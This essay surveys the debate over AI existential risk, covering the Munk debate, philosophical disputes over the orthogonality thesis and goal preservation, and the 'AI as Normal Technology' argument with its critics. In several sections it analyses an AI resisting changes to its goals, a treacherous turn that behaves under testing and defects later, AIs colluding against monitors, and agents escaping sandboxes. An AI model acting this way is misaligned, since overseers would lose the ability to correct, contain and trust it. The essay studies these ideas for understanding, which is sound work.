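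The last row is von Wendt's reconstruction, because nobody on stage mentioned the orthogonality thesis by name. The answer he attributes to Mitchell is about what a machine understands, so it does not contradict the thesis.

The largest disagreement was over the probability of an existential catastrophe. Von Wendt puts Tegmark's estimate above 10 percent. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Byrnes, citing the book *The Precipice*, puts at about one in a million per century. The two figures differ by a factor of about a hundred thousand. With eight billion people alive, the expected losses would be about 800 million lives and 8,000 lives, respectively.

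### "We will solve it"

Byrnes's *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023) lists five ways the speakers talked past each other. They kept changing the subject to when dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the resolution mentions neither. Byrnes says that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. The speakers also confused whether a danger exists with what governments should do about it. Byrnes rated the danger very high but was still weakly against a ban on large training runs. Both sides also chose arguments partly for the mood they conveyed.

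Byrnes argued at most length against Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. He said the claim assumes that the resolution is false, because a 10 percent chance of extinction would deserve attention even if discussing it did distract people. One reader replied that public attention is limited and that it is legitimate to ask people to direct it sensibly. Byrnes agreed that such choices have to be made, but said they depend on the probability of extinction, which was the point in dispute.

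The confusion that matters most for LeCun's argument is about whether to judge the threat with or without efforts to make AI safe. LeCun said there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it. Tegmark and Bengio said people must admit the threat so that they will deal with it. On stage, Bengio told LeCun that proposing solutions meant granting "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed" (quoted in *Munk Debate on AI: a few observations and opinions*, 2025). Byrnes compares the two views to two ways of looking at fire. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a modern city, but the fire chief, whose work is the reason they don't, has to treat a spreading fire as an extremely serious danger.

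Whether "we will solve it" counts against the resolution depends on whether the problem would be solved anyway. Below his post, Byrnes offered a comparison that favours LeCun. If every human jumped off a cliff at the same moment, humanity would die out, but nobody calls that an existential risk, because it isn't going to happen and nobody has to work to prevent it. He thought LeCun saw AI in roughly this way. But LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe would be "a difficult, arduous engineering project", which suggests he thinks the danger does take work to prevent and is confident that the work will succeed.

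He could still be right that the department will do its job without anyone believing in an existential threat, since customers reject dangerous products. Another of von Wendt's readers objected that safety from extinction is a common good, so companies will supply too little of it. An airline whose jets crash loses customers, so it has a strong reason to buy safe engines. An AI company bears only a tiny share of the harm from a disaster that affects everyone, including people who never used its product, and it has to keep up with its rivals.

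The resolution's wording allowed the speakers to avoid this question. Tegmark said that his side was only arguing that the risk was not zero, while LeCun called it negligible, and both can be true. Gans firmly opposed the resolution before and after the debate, for reasons of his own, but he wrote that LeCun had made him "very nervous" about trusting the scientists to sort out the problems.

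## The philosophers' version: a general intelligence would question its own goals

By the time of the Munk Debate, philosophers had been disputing Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for several years. Some of its critics argue that a mind with general intelligence would examine its own goals and would not keep one as silly as making paperclips. This version of the objection does not depend on engineers being sensible or on a machine understanding what people mean.

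### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for catastrophe to two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and, as the orthogonality thesis holds, any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It seems to follow that we might face a superintelligence with a terrible goal and have no way to stop it. Müller and Cannon, who were both at Eindhoven University of Technology, accept each premise on its own. They deny that the two can work together, because "intelligence" means something different in each. Their objection has four steps:

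1. A machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more.
2. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals one already has.
3. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them.
4. So no single kind of intelligence makes both premises true, and the argument for catastrophe fails.

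Bostrom's wording gives the objection some support. He describes a superintelligence as better than humans in practically every field, presumably including ethics, but the intelligence in his orthogonality thesis is only skill at matching means to ends.

Müller and Cannon support step 1 with game-playing programs. Chess programs already beat every human but threaten nobody, because they know nothing beyond the board. In the disaster stories, such a program becomes dangerous by looking beyond its game. Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. It realizes that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and finally that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet in these stories it never realizes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary, because a machine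 that can look beyond the board and notice its power supply should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth having.

For step 3 they point to people, who reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. They also compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may choose to lose one battle to win the war.

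The comparison helps their opponents as much as it helps them. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, a goal she never questions. She is revising an instrumental goal to serve a final one, which any competent paperclip maximizer can do. She would be reflecting on her final goal if she decided that the war was unjust and resigned. People can do that, so the objection still stands, but its defenders now need a reason to expect the same of a machine.

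Müller and Cannon think a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe. They also allow that they may have made a mistake somewhere.

Suppose they are right, and a machine that a stationery company built to make as many paperclips as possible does reconsider its goal. It might lose interest in paperclips and start collecting sand. It might work out that the company wanted only as many useful paperclips as it could sell, and make those. Or it might decide that making paperclips is a poor use of its talents while people are starving, and give the company's money to famine relief. The AI revises its goal in all three cases, but only the second revision moves it towards what its designers meant, which is the only outcome the misunderstanding objection promises. Philosophers in this debate often slide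 from "it would change its goals" to "it would change them for the better", and from there to "it would do what we wanted".

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Olle Häggström, the mathematician whose heat-seeking missile example Torres had borrowed, replied within three months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, since by definition it can do whatever we can. But he argues that it needs a standard to decide that another goal is better, and while it is still deliberating, its only standard is its present goal.

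Suppose the machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day and expects to run for another 100 days. Something prompts it to ask whether it should devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It scores the two options by the number of paperclips they lead to:

keep the goal: 100 × 1,000 = 100,000

switch to ecosystems: 0

So the AI keeps its goal. Even if it knows everything about ecosystems, including how much people love them, its decision is the same. Bostrom's claim that most agents would try to preserve their final goals rests on this reasoning.

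The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them.

He treats the thoughts missing from the Go program in the same way. Greater intelligence makes some beliefs harder to reach, because a cleverer mind is less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. The machine can consider the thought as easily as we can, and it rejects it. (Müller and Cannon had foreseen a defence along these lines, and complained that people who hold it can't even discuss whether human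 extinction is bad. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical of objective morality and says he discusses ethics almost every day.)

Häggström objects to step 2 of their argument. He accepts step 3 as a claim about what a general intelligence is able to do, but denies that this ability limits the orthogonality thesis to narrow machines. A mind could have every human faculty, use all of them to think about its goals, and still want paperclips. He also doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence, because he can't think of a mental skill that doesn't serve some goal. This doubt is more contentious, but his reply works without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains that philosophers have long disputed whether instrumental rationality is the whole of practical reason, partly because a positive answer seems to threaten the authority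 of morality.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it, and argues that Müller and Cannon have shown only the ability. He also has to explain why humans revise their final goals. One of his answers is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not quite true, since hunger strikers override the drive for food, though they still feel hungry. His other answer is that minds may differ, so goals and intelligence could be independent in AI even if they are linked in humans.

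### When the argument fails

Even a single-minded machine will sometimes change its goal. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI, devoted to ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximizer and reads its code. If the captive keeps its goal, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If the captive rewrites itself to care about ecosystems, the stronger AI will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Because the captive values only paperclips, it should obey at once. The new goal in such a bargain is whatever the stronger party demands, which might have nothing to do with what the designers wanted.

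Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more general challenge in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality never obliges an agent to keep its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires. She stops on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she is not failing to pursue it. They conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

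A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that her mistake happens when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she chooses something that she knows will prevent it. Other commenters traced the disagreement to how an agent values its future. Let V₀ be a score by today's goal and V₁ a score by whatever goal the agent has tomorrow. An agent could value a two-day plan in either of these ways:

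by today's goal throughout: V₀(today) + V₀(tomorrow)

by the goal it has on each day: V₀(today) + V₁(tomorrow)

Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips or bake ten cakes a day, and currently cares only about paperclips. If it judges a two-day plan by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 10 + 10 = 20 and switching to cakes overnight scores 10 + 0 = 10, so it resists the change. If it judges each day by that day's goal, it scores 20 either way and has no reason to resist. A strange weakness of the second method is that the machine would immediately adopt any goal it was offered that scored 1,000 for doing nothing.

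Southan denied that the paper assumes the day-by-day method, and said it claims only that dropping a goal wouldn't be irrational, not that AI systems will do it. A commenter suggested that people will probably build machines that protect their goals anyway, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for useful machines that aren't. Southan found this plausible. The critic seems right about Marian, whose goal is a blue wall, not just a day of painting. But the argument for goal preservation applies only to an agent that judges its whole future by its present goal, and whether a given AI does this depends on how people built and trained it.

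Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at Liverpool, had earlier raised practical doubts in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She points out that an agent resists a change to its goal only if it foresees the change. No agent can have a perfect model of the world, since the model would have to be as complex as the world, so even a pure maximizer might alter its goal by accident. Real systems may also settle for a good enough action when time is short, or prefer a safe option to one with a higher expected score. And in some branches of AI, a goal is a state to bring about, such as having enough paperclips, rather than a quantity to maximize.

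A machine whose goal is only to have enough paperclips has much less reason to protect that goal once it has them, though Bostrom's example of a machine that endlessly recounts its 32 paperclips suggests we shouldn't rely on this. None of Dennis's cases gives a reason to expect a goal to change in a particular direction, and a goal that changes by accident is no more likely to move towards the designers' wishes than away from them.

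### Goals that need interpreting

The sum that came to 100,000 also assumes that the machine knows exactly what to count. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig disputes this assumption, arguing that an agent's goal cannot be separate from its picture of the world, because it has to understand the goal in terms of that picture. Even a goal stated in precise technical language depends on such a picture. A metre is defined as the distance light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so a goal that mentions metres relies on our physics.

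Totschnig asks what we would do with an old instruction that mentioned phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could read it as its writers understood it and conclude that nobody can carry it out. Or we could try to guess what they would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. An AI that came to understand the world better than its makers did would face the same choice about their instructions.

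This does damage the argument for goal preservation, because a machine can't protect its goal by calculating if the calculation depends on an interpretation it hasn't settled. Bostrom, whom Totschnig quotes, accepts that an AI might go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions and find that its earlier ideas about value were confused. But Totschnig thinks we can't foresee how the machine will understand our words, so he doesn't predict that it will choose the generous reading. He treats this unpredictability as a reason to give up hope of controlling it.

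He also makes an argument he regards as incontrovertible. A general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seem valid by the values it recognizes. But it doesn't follow from what the machine knows about goals that it would give up its own. A stamp collector may agree that no principle makes stamps worth collecting and still collect them. A machine could likewise know that a careless engineer had chosen its goal on a whim, and still choose whichever action leads to the most paperclips.

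Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a paperclip maximizer, but that we can't hope to control a superhuman AI either. He cites Loosemore on the absurdity of the disaster stories, but thinks the machine may rewrite itself into almost anything, not necessarily the safe machine Loosemore describes.

Steve Petersen draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same vagueness. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), a chapter published the following year in a book on robot ethics, he starts by asking what counts as a paperclip. A paperclip maximizer would have to decide whether to count staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap on first use, and clips in a computer simulation. It would also have to decide whether an object still counts if it could never hold paper, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more such objects. If a paperclip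 needs some chance of being useful, the machine must leave some people alive.

Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine must learn the details of its final goal. Petersen calls the difficulty with this Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Yet people seem able to improve their final goals. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it.

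Petersen proposes that an agent can fill in a vague goal by looking for the version that coheres best with its beliefs and other aims, all of which are open to revision. Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she must hire thugs to drag her there. She seems less like one person with odd tastes than like two people in conflict.

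A coherent agent must therefore treat its later selves as partners in one project. Because software can copy and rewrite itself, there may be no sharp difference between a machine's later self and its descendant. Petersen follows Bostrom's suggestion that purposes might be a better guide to an agent's identity than bodies, and that agents pursuing the same purpose belong to one "teleological thread". He then extends the thread back to the machine's designers, since the machine can see that they aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. It will fill in the missing details of "maximize paperclips" by asking what its designers wanted, which was useful paperclips. Since their goals are bound up with other people's, it will end up looking for the most coherent version of everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this may be what ethical reasoning is.

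Among these philosophers, Petersen comes closest to restating the misunderstanding objection. He gives a reason why a machine that knows what its designers meant would act on it, a claim about compliance that Pinker left undefended. But the reason depends on the backward extension, which Petersen acknowledges is his own addition to premises Bostrom accepts. An agent benefits from keeping its successors loyal because they will go on producing what it wants, but it gains nothing comparable from being loyal to its predecessors. If the paperclip maximizer already has a settled idea of a paperclip, satisfying the stationery company won't increase the number of paperclips.

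Petersen's best answer is that there is no settled idea at this stage, and while the goal is only half specified, the wishes of the people who specified it are an obvious place to look for the rest. This is persuasive for a machine that treats its goal as an instruction to interpret, but it fails for a goal simple enough to state exactly, such as making clips of a certain alloy, shape and range of sizes. Petersen admits that if such a goal could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He relies on roughly six claims, and if they were independent, each would need to be about 82 percent likely for all six to have a 30 percent chance of holding.

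The designers may also have no wishes about some of the questions the machine faces. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that it would be difficult to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Petersen's list suggests one reason. The stationery company has probably never had an opinion about simulated paperclips, so the machine could understand the company perfectly and still not find an answer.

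### Towards what is right

Müller and Cannon expect the machine's reflections to be ethical, but don't claim that they would lead it back to its designers' wishes. Häggström replies that a Go-playing AI could agree that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still not see why this should matter to a Go player. Ethics would stop the AI only if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but concedes that if it were true it would undo most of his case, including his answer to Lindenfors, which assumed that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

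Dung reports a 2020 survey of philosophers that covers two of these conditions. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings a reason or motive to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that believers in objective moral truth are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle the question, but these figures make it hard to treat the escape route as widely accepted.

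Dung then argues that this route fails even if internalism is true. An amoralist, perhaps a psychopath who is a professor of moral philosophy, could tell you what you ought to do and write excellent papers about it, yet feel no inclination to do it. A strict internalist accepts that such a person could exist but denies that the professor's moral judgements are genuine. Similarly, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and still kill us all to make paperclips. Internalists would say that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting". Müller and Cannon had asked anyone who believes in moral insight without moral motivation to defend the idea. This example is a good defence, because the professor has the moral knowledge without the motive, whatever we call that state of mind.

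Dung also says that to change his mind, critics would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Mitchell's claim that values come with general intelligence is one attempt. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is another. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Like Mitchell's claim, its argument works better as a forecast than as a refutation. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, also argues from evolution, but concludes that competition among self-improving agents would favour those that value intelligence itself, so their goals would approach neither human morality nor paperclips.

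Even a machine that became truly moral might not do what its designers wanted. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those truths whether or not its designers like the result. Häggström takes an extreme example from Bostrom, in which the correct morality is to maximize pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to convert all matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise for designers who could still choose the machine's values, in which it converts nearly everything but leaves humanity the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They say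 that this would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk", though most people who worry about AI would probably still call it one.

Researchers have begun to study the difference between a good AI and an obedient one in language models. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares models trained on written constitutions that describe a virtuous agent, a subordinate agent or a generic helpful and harmless one. It tests how willing the models are to endorse or adopt behaviour that would endanger humanity if a far more powerful AI adopted it. Training a model to defer to human authorities substantially reduced this willingness, but it also made it easier for users to get the model to do other harmful things.

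## The argument from how technology is adopted: AI as Normal Technology

The philosophers argue about what a superintelligence would do with a foolish goal, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how a machine with such a goal would gain power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they argue that people hand over responsibility gradually, so they would stop using a machine that carried out its instructions in absurd ways long before it could cause a global catastrophe. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects but remained tools.

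### From the book to the essay

The essay follows their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), much of which is about AI products that don't work. Chapter 5 is about whether advanced AI threatens human existence. In their newsletter post *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, they say that in this chapter they find "several shortcomings and fallacies" in popular discussion of the threat.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee summarizes the chapter in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* (Understanding AI, 2024). Three of the principles are about why AI will improve gradually, for example because it needs data that comes only from slow and costly experience in the real world. Another, about power, bears more directly on the paperclip story. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humans dominate the planet because of their technology, and that prehistoric people could shape their surroundings only slightly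 more than animals could. They see AI as another technology that makes people more powerful, and see no reason to think that an AI acting alone, or against its creators, will be more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are right, a paperclip maximizer would face many people equipped with machines about as good as itself, and it would hardly matter whether it had understood its instructions.

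The legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed the book and the later essays for Jotwell in June 2026. He found that chapter 5 contains the argument from slow adoption only "in inchoate form". The 2025 essay develops it and applies it directly to the paperclip story.

### A robot sent for paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor present the paperclip story as a fear that a machine would take its goal literally, and reply that this fear rests on "dubious assumptions about how technology is deployed in the real world".

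"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. Taking this literally, the robot might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The paper argues that organizations give a system consequential work only after it has done less important work reliably, so this robot would never be put in charge of a factory. The paper calls this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology", not a lucky accident.

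Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of Steven Pinker's claim about testing. Pinker said that nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the universe without testing it first. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long series of trials in real use, with the stakes rising step by step.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require the robot to be clever or to know what its owner meant. A robot might steal paperclips because it doesn't realize that its owner would object, or it might know and steal them anyway because it cares only about speed. Either way, the police visit the owner, who switches the robot off. The standard reply to the original objection, that a machine may understand us and not care, therefore doesn't answer this argument. They do write as if the danger were misinterpretation, which defenders of the paperclip story would deny,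 but their argument works just as well against the version those defenders prefer.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much trust a run of successful errands can justify. Suppose the robot misbehaves at random on 1 percent of its errands. The chance that it completes 300 in a row without trouble is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 300 clean errands are fairly good evidence that the robot goes wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Equally good evidence that it goes wrong less than once in a million errands would take about three million clean ones. Gradual trust is therefore good at weeding out machines that misbehave often but poor at finding rare faults. It can still work if people can survive a rare fault and learn from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a forum post, assumes the opposite about very capable AI, saying that a model can be dangerous without being error-prone because "It could only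 take one case."

The calculation also assumes that the later errands resemble the earlier ones. A robot that pays when the shop is open, but would break in if it were closed, can run any number of daytime errands without anyone learning that it would break in. Engineers who know why a machine works can often predict how it will behave in conditions they never tried. This is harder with AI, which Ethan Zuckerman's reply in Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), calls "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

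### Do people adopt AI this way?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the self-driving car, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand their trials. Waymo, known for its caution, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference in success, though they leave Tesla's fate open. Four companies in one industry are a small sample, but they show how carelessness can set a company back when a crash has a visible victim and usually an obvious culprit.

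Narayanan and Kapoor also supply the best counterexample, social media. The algorithms that choose what people see may have done a lot of harm, but researchers still dispute how much, so the companies had little reason to fear for their reputations. Competition pushed them towards more aggressive recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The thieving robot resembles the transport case, because everyone can tell that it has gone wrong. If a system's harm is hard to trace, "immediate shutdown and redesign" is much less likely.

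The essay also includes faulty systems that passed their tests. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctors' own diagnoses. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complicated models, but it also shows that an unreliable tool can reach patients even in a field as cautious as medicine. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to chat for more than a few turns. People discovered these faults in use, which is how gradual trust is supposed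 to work, and the chatbot at least did little damage.

The most substantial reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at virtually every task within a few years. They answer the passage about testing with the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X. Grok's makers told it to avoid political correctness, apparently without checking how literally it would take this, and it declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The site took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

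Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count Grok as support for their argument, since an over-literal system failed in a low-stakes setting and people noticed within hours. But they also predict that such a failure will keep the system away from more important work. That same summer, according to Alexander and his colleagues, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok. A contract doesn't put a chatbot in charge of anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. Still, the exclusion matters a good deal, because an army is one of the places where a misbehaving machine could do the most harm.

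Alexander and his colleagues also argue that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that buys a prediction tool holds meetings, signs contracts and trains its staff. A doctor who wants to check a treatment plan types it into ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. The most aggressive users would then determine how fast AI is adopted, and a careful institution might never get the chance to run a trial.

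Narayanan and Kapoor addressed this sort of statistic in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, because an unreliable assistant can still catch mistakes. Malpractice law and professional codes also discourage doctors from handing over the decision. The two surveys evidently asked different questions, so the figures don't settle how far doctors rely on AI. Doctors remain responsible for their patients, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on, but the trial period in which an organization watches a new system do minor jobs is largely missing.

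By 2026 the complaint had become blunter. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the passage about testing and replies that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions. It cites AI's wide use in the US armed forces and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes". This access shows that the period in which AI gets only minor tasks can be short, since the models had existed in anything like their present form for only a few years. It doesn't prove that nobody tested the systems first.

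The same post disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". The writer argues that the leading companies are in a race, and that a company can move faster if it tolerates some errors. Even a company that cares about safety may hurry if it believes that arriving first with a well-behaved machine is the only way to prevent a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories all went through races to cut corners on safety, which stopped once regulation made companies pay for their accidents. History supports them on how such races end, but many workers and passengers died before the rules arrived. Max Tegmark's answer to Yann LeCun's comparison with turbojets, that people can learn from failures only if they survive them, applies here too.

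Gradual trust also depends on a machine having only the access people have chosen to give it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through what LeCun called badly designed sandboxes, so nobody had to decide to trust them with another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for such an escape, which they treat as a misalignment problem, and propose hardening the systems an escaped agent might attack. This is sound advice, but it is separate from the argument about the robot and the shop.

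### A machine that behaves while people are watching

The robot in the example reveals that it is misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge what they call a more sophisticated concern, that a system might appear aligned during testing and early use, then turn harmful once it had enough power. This is essentially Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn. Earned trust doesn't protect against it, because a robot that wanted to run the factory would pay for its paperclips every time to gain that trust.

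*AI as Normal Technology* calls deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and gives several reasons for thinking that defenders have the advantage. Leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, so developers now test for it as a standard part of safety evaluation. Better AI makes deception easier, but also easier to detect. Defenders can examine the system's internals and put many obstacles between it and any serious harm. For example, an AI agent might have access only to the files it needs for its task, and a bank's financial controls would apply to it as they do to an employee.

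Examining the machine would partly address John Danaher's worry about the treacherous turn, that we couldn't tell a dangerous machine from a safe one by observation until disaster struck. If researchers could read a network's aims from its internal workings, they would have evidence that didn't depend on its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the value of such examination depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. This part of their case is therefore a forecast about a young science, while the evidence that organizations promote reliable tools and drop unreliable ones goes back much further.

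Alexander and his colleagues agree that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, mainly because they buy time, but doubt that they would hold against a much cleverer AI. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals but useless against Israel's intelligence service. So spy agencies don't only lock their doors; they also check whether their own employees are working for the enemy. Alexander's group thinks AI developers will likewise have to make sure that their AIs are on their side. They would need to do this even if they used one AI to watch another, because two AIs with bad goals might make a deal with each other.

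The disagreement therefore depends on how capable the machines will become. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people will use the same AI, and that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. The argument about the robot did not depend on any view about superintelligence, but their answer to the deceptive machine assumes that no machine will ever outclass the people and tools that check it.

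"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will have little room to surpass people except at a few tasks, such as chess, where speed is decisive. In particular, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for control, since a machine that could talk its operators into anything would not need to hide.

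*AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that both predictions are failing. For forecasting, it cites a projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by about mid-2027. For persuasion, it cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than a human in one-to-one debates. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained that they would find such experiments unconvincing because a person risks nothing by changing their mind in a debate, whereas an operator who disables a safeguard may lose his job. The distinction is reasonable, but people do lose a great deal to human fraudsters, so a machine only as persuasive as a good fraudster could cause trouble.

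The post's other example is chess. For years after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer playing together would beat the strongest computer. The writer estimates that the human partner became useless around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is the exception they allowed for. The writer replies that predicting the shapes of proteins was never a matter of speed, and that human methods had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. This is good evidence that human performance can be well below what is possible. It is less clear how far this applies to catching a liar, where the people would also have AI tools.

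### What they mean by "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could find out. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. The asteroid was either on course to hit us or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate of 10 percent for the risk of nuclear war in the next decade would be different, because it would mostly reflect how unpredictably events may unfold, and more observation wouldn't remove that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think the paperclip story depends on assumptions that may or may not hold for the AI systems people actually build.

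So the label doesn't mean that the risk is small. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the assumptions are false, which would make the risk zero, and that if they are true the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10% = 5%

A 5 percent risk of nuclear war would be just as large as a 5 percent risk from AI, but research could move the figure for AI to zero or to 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this calculation. They say nobody has a sound basis for such numbers, because there are no similar past events to draw on, as insurers have with car accidents, and no exact model, as there is for poker. They want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty and to prefer measures that help whichever side is right. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, which they think would concentrate power and create single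 points of failure.

Alexander and his colleagues reply that the distinction doesn't hold up, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16 to 40 percent. Someone who could see the future would put both risks at either zero or 100 percent. They also think the label "speculative" encourages a dangerous habit of acting as if something were certainly safe because you are very uncertain about it. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. The other observed that the world rarely changes quickly and thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Alexander's group thinks the word "speculative" reflects the second attitude.

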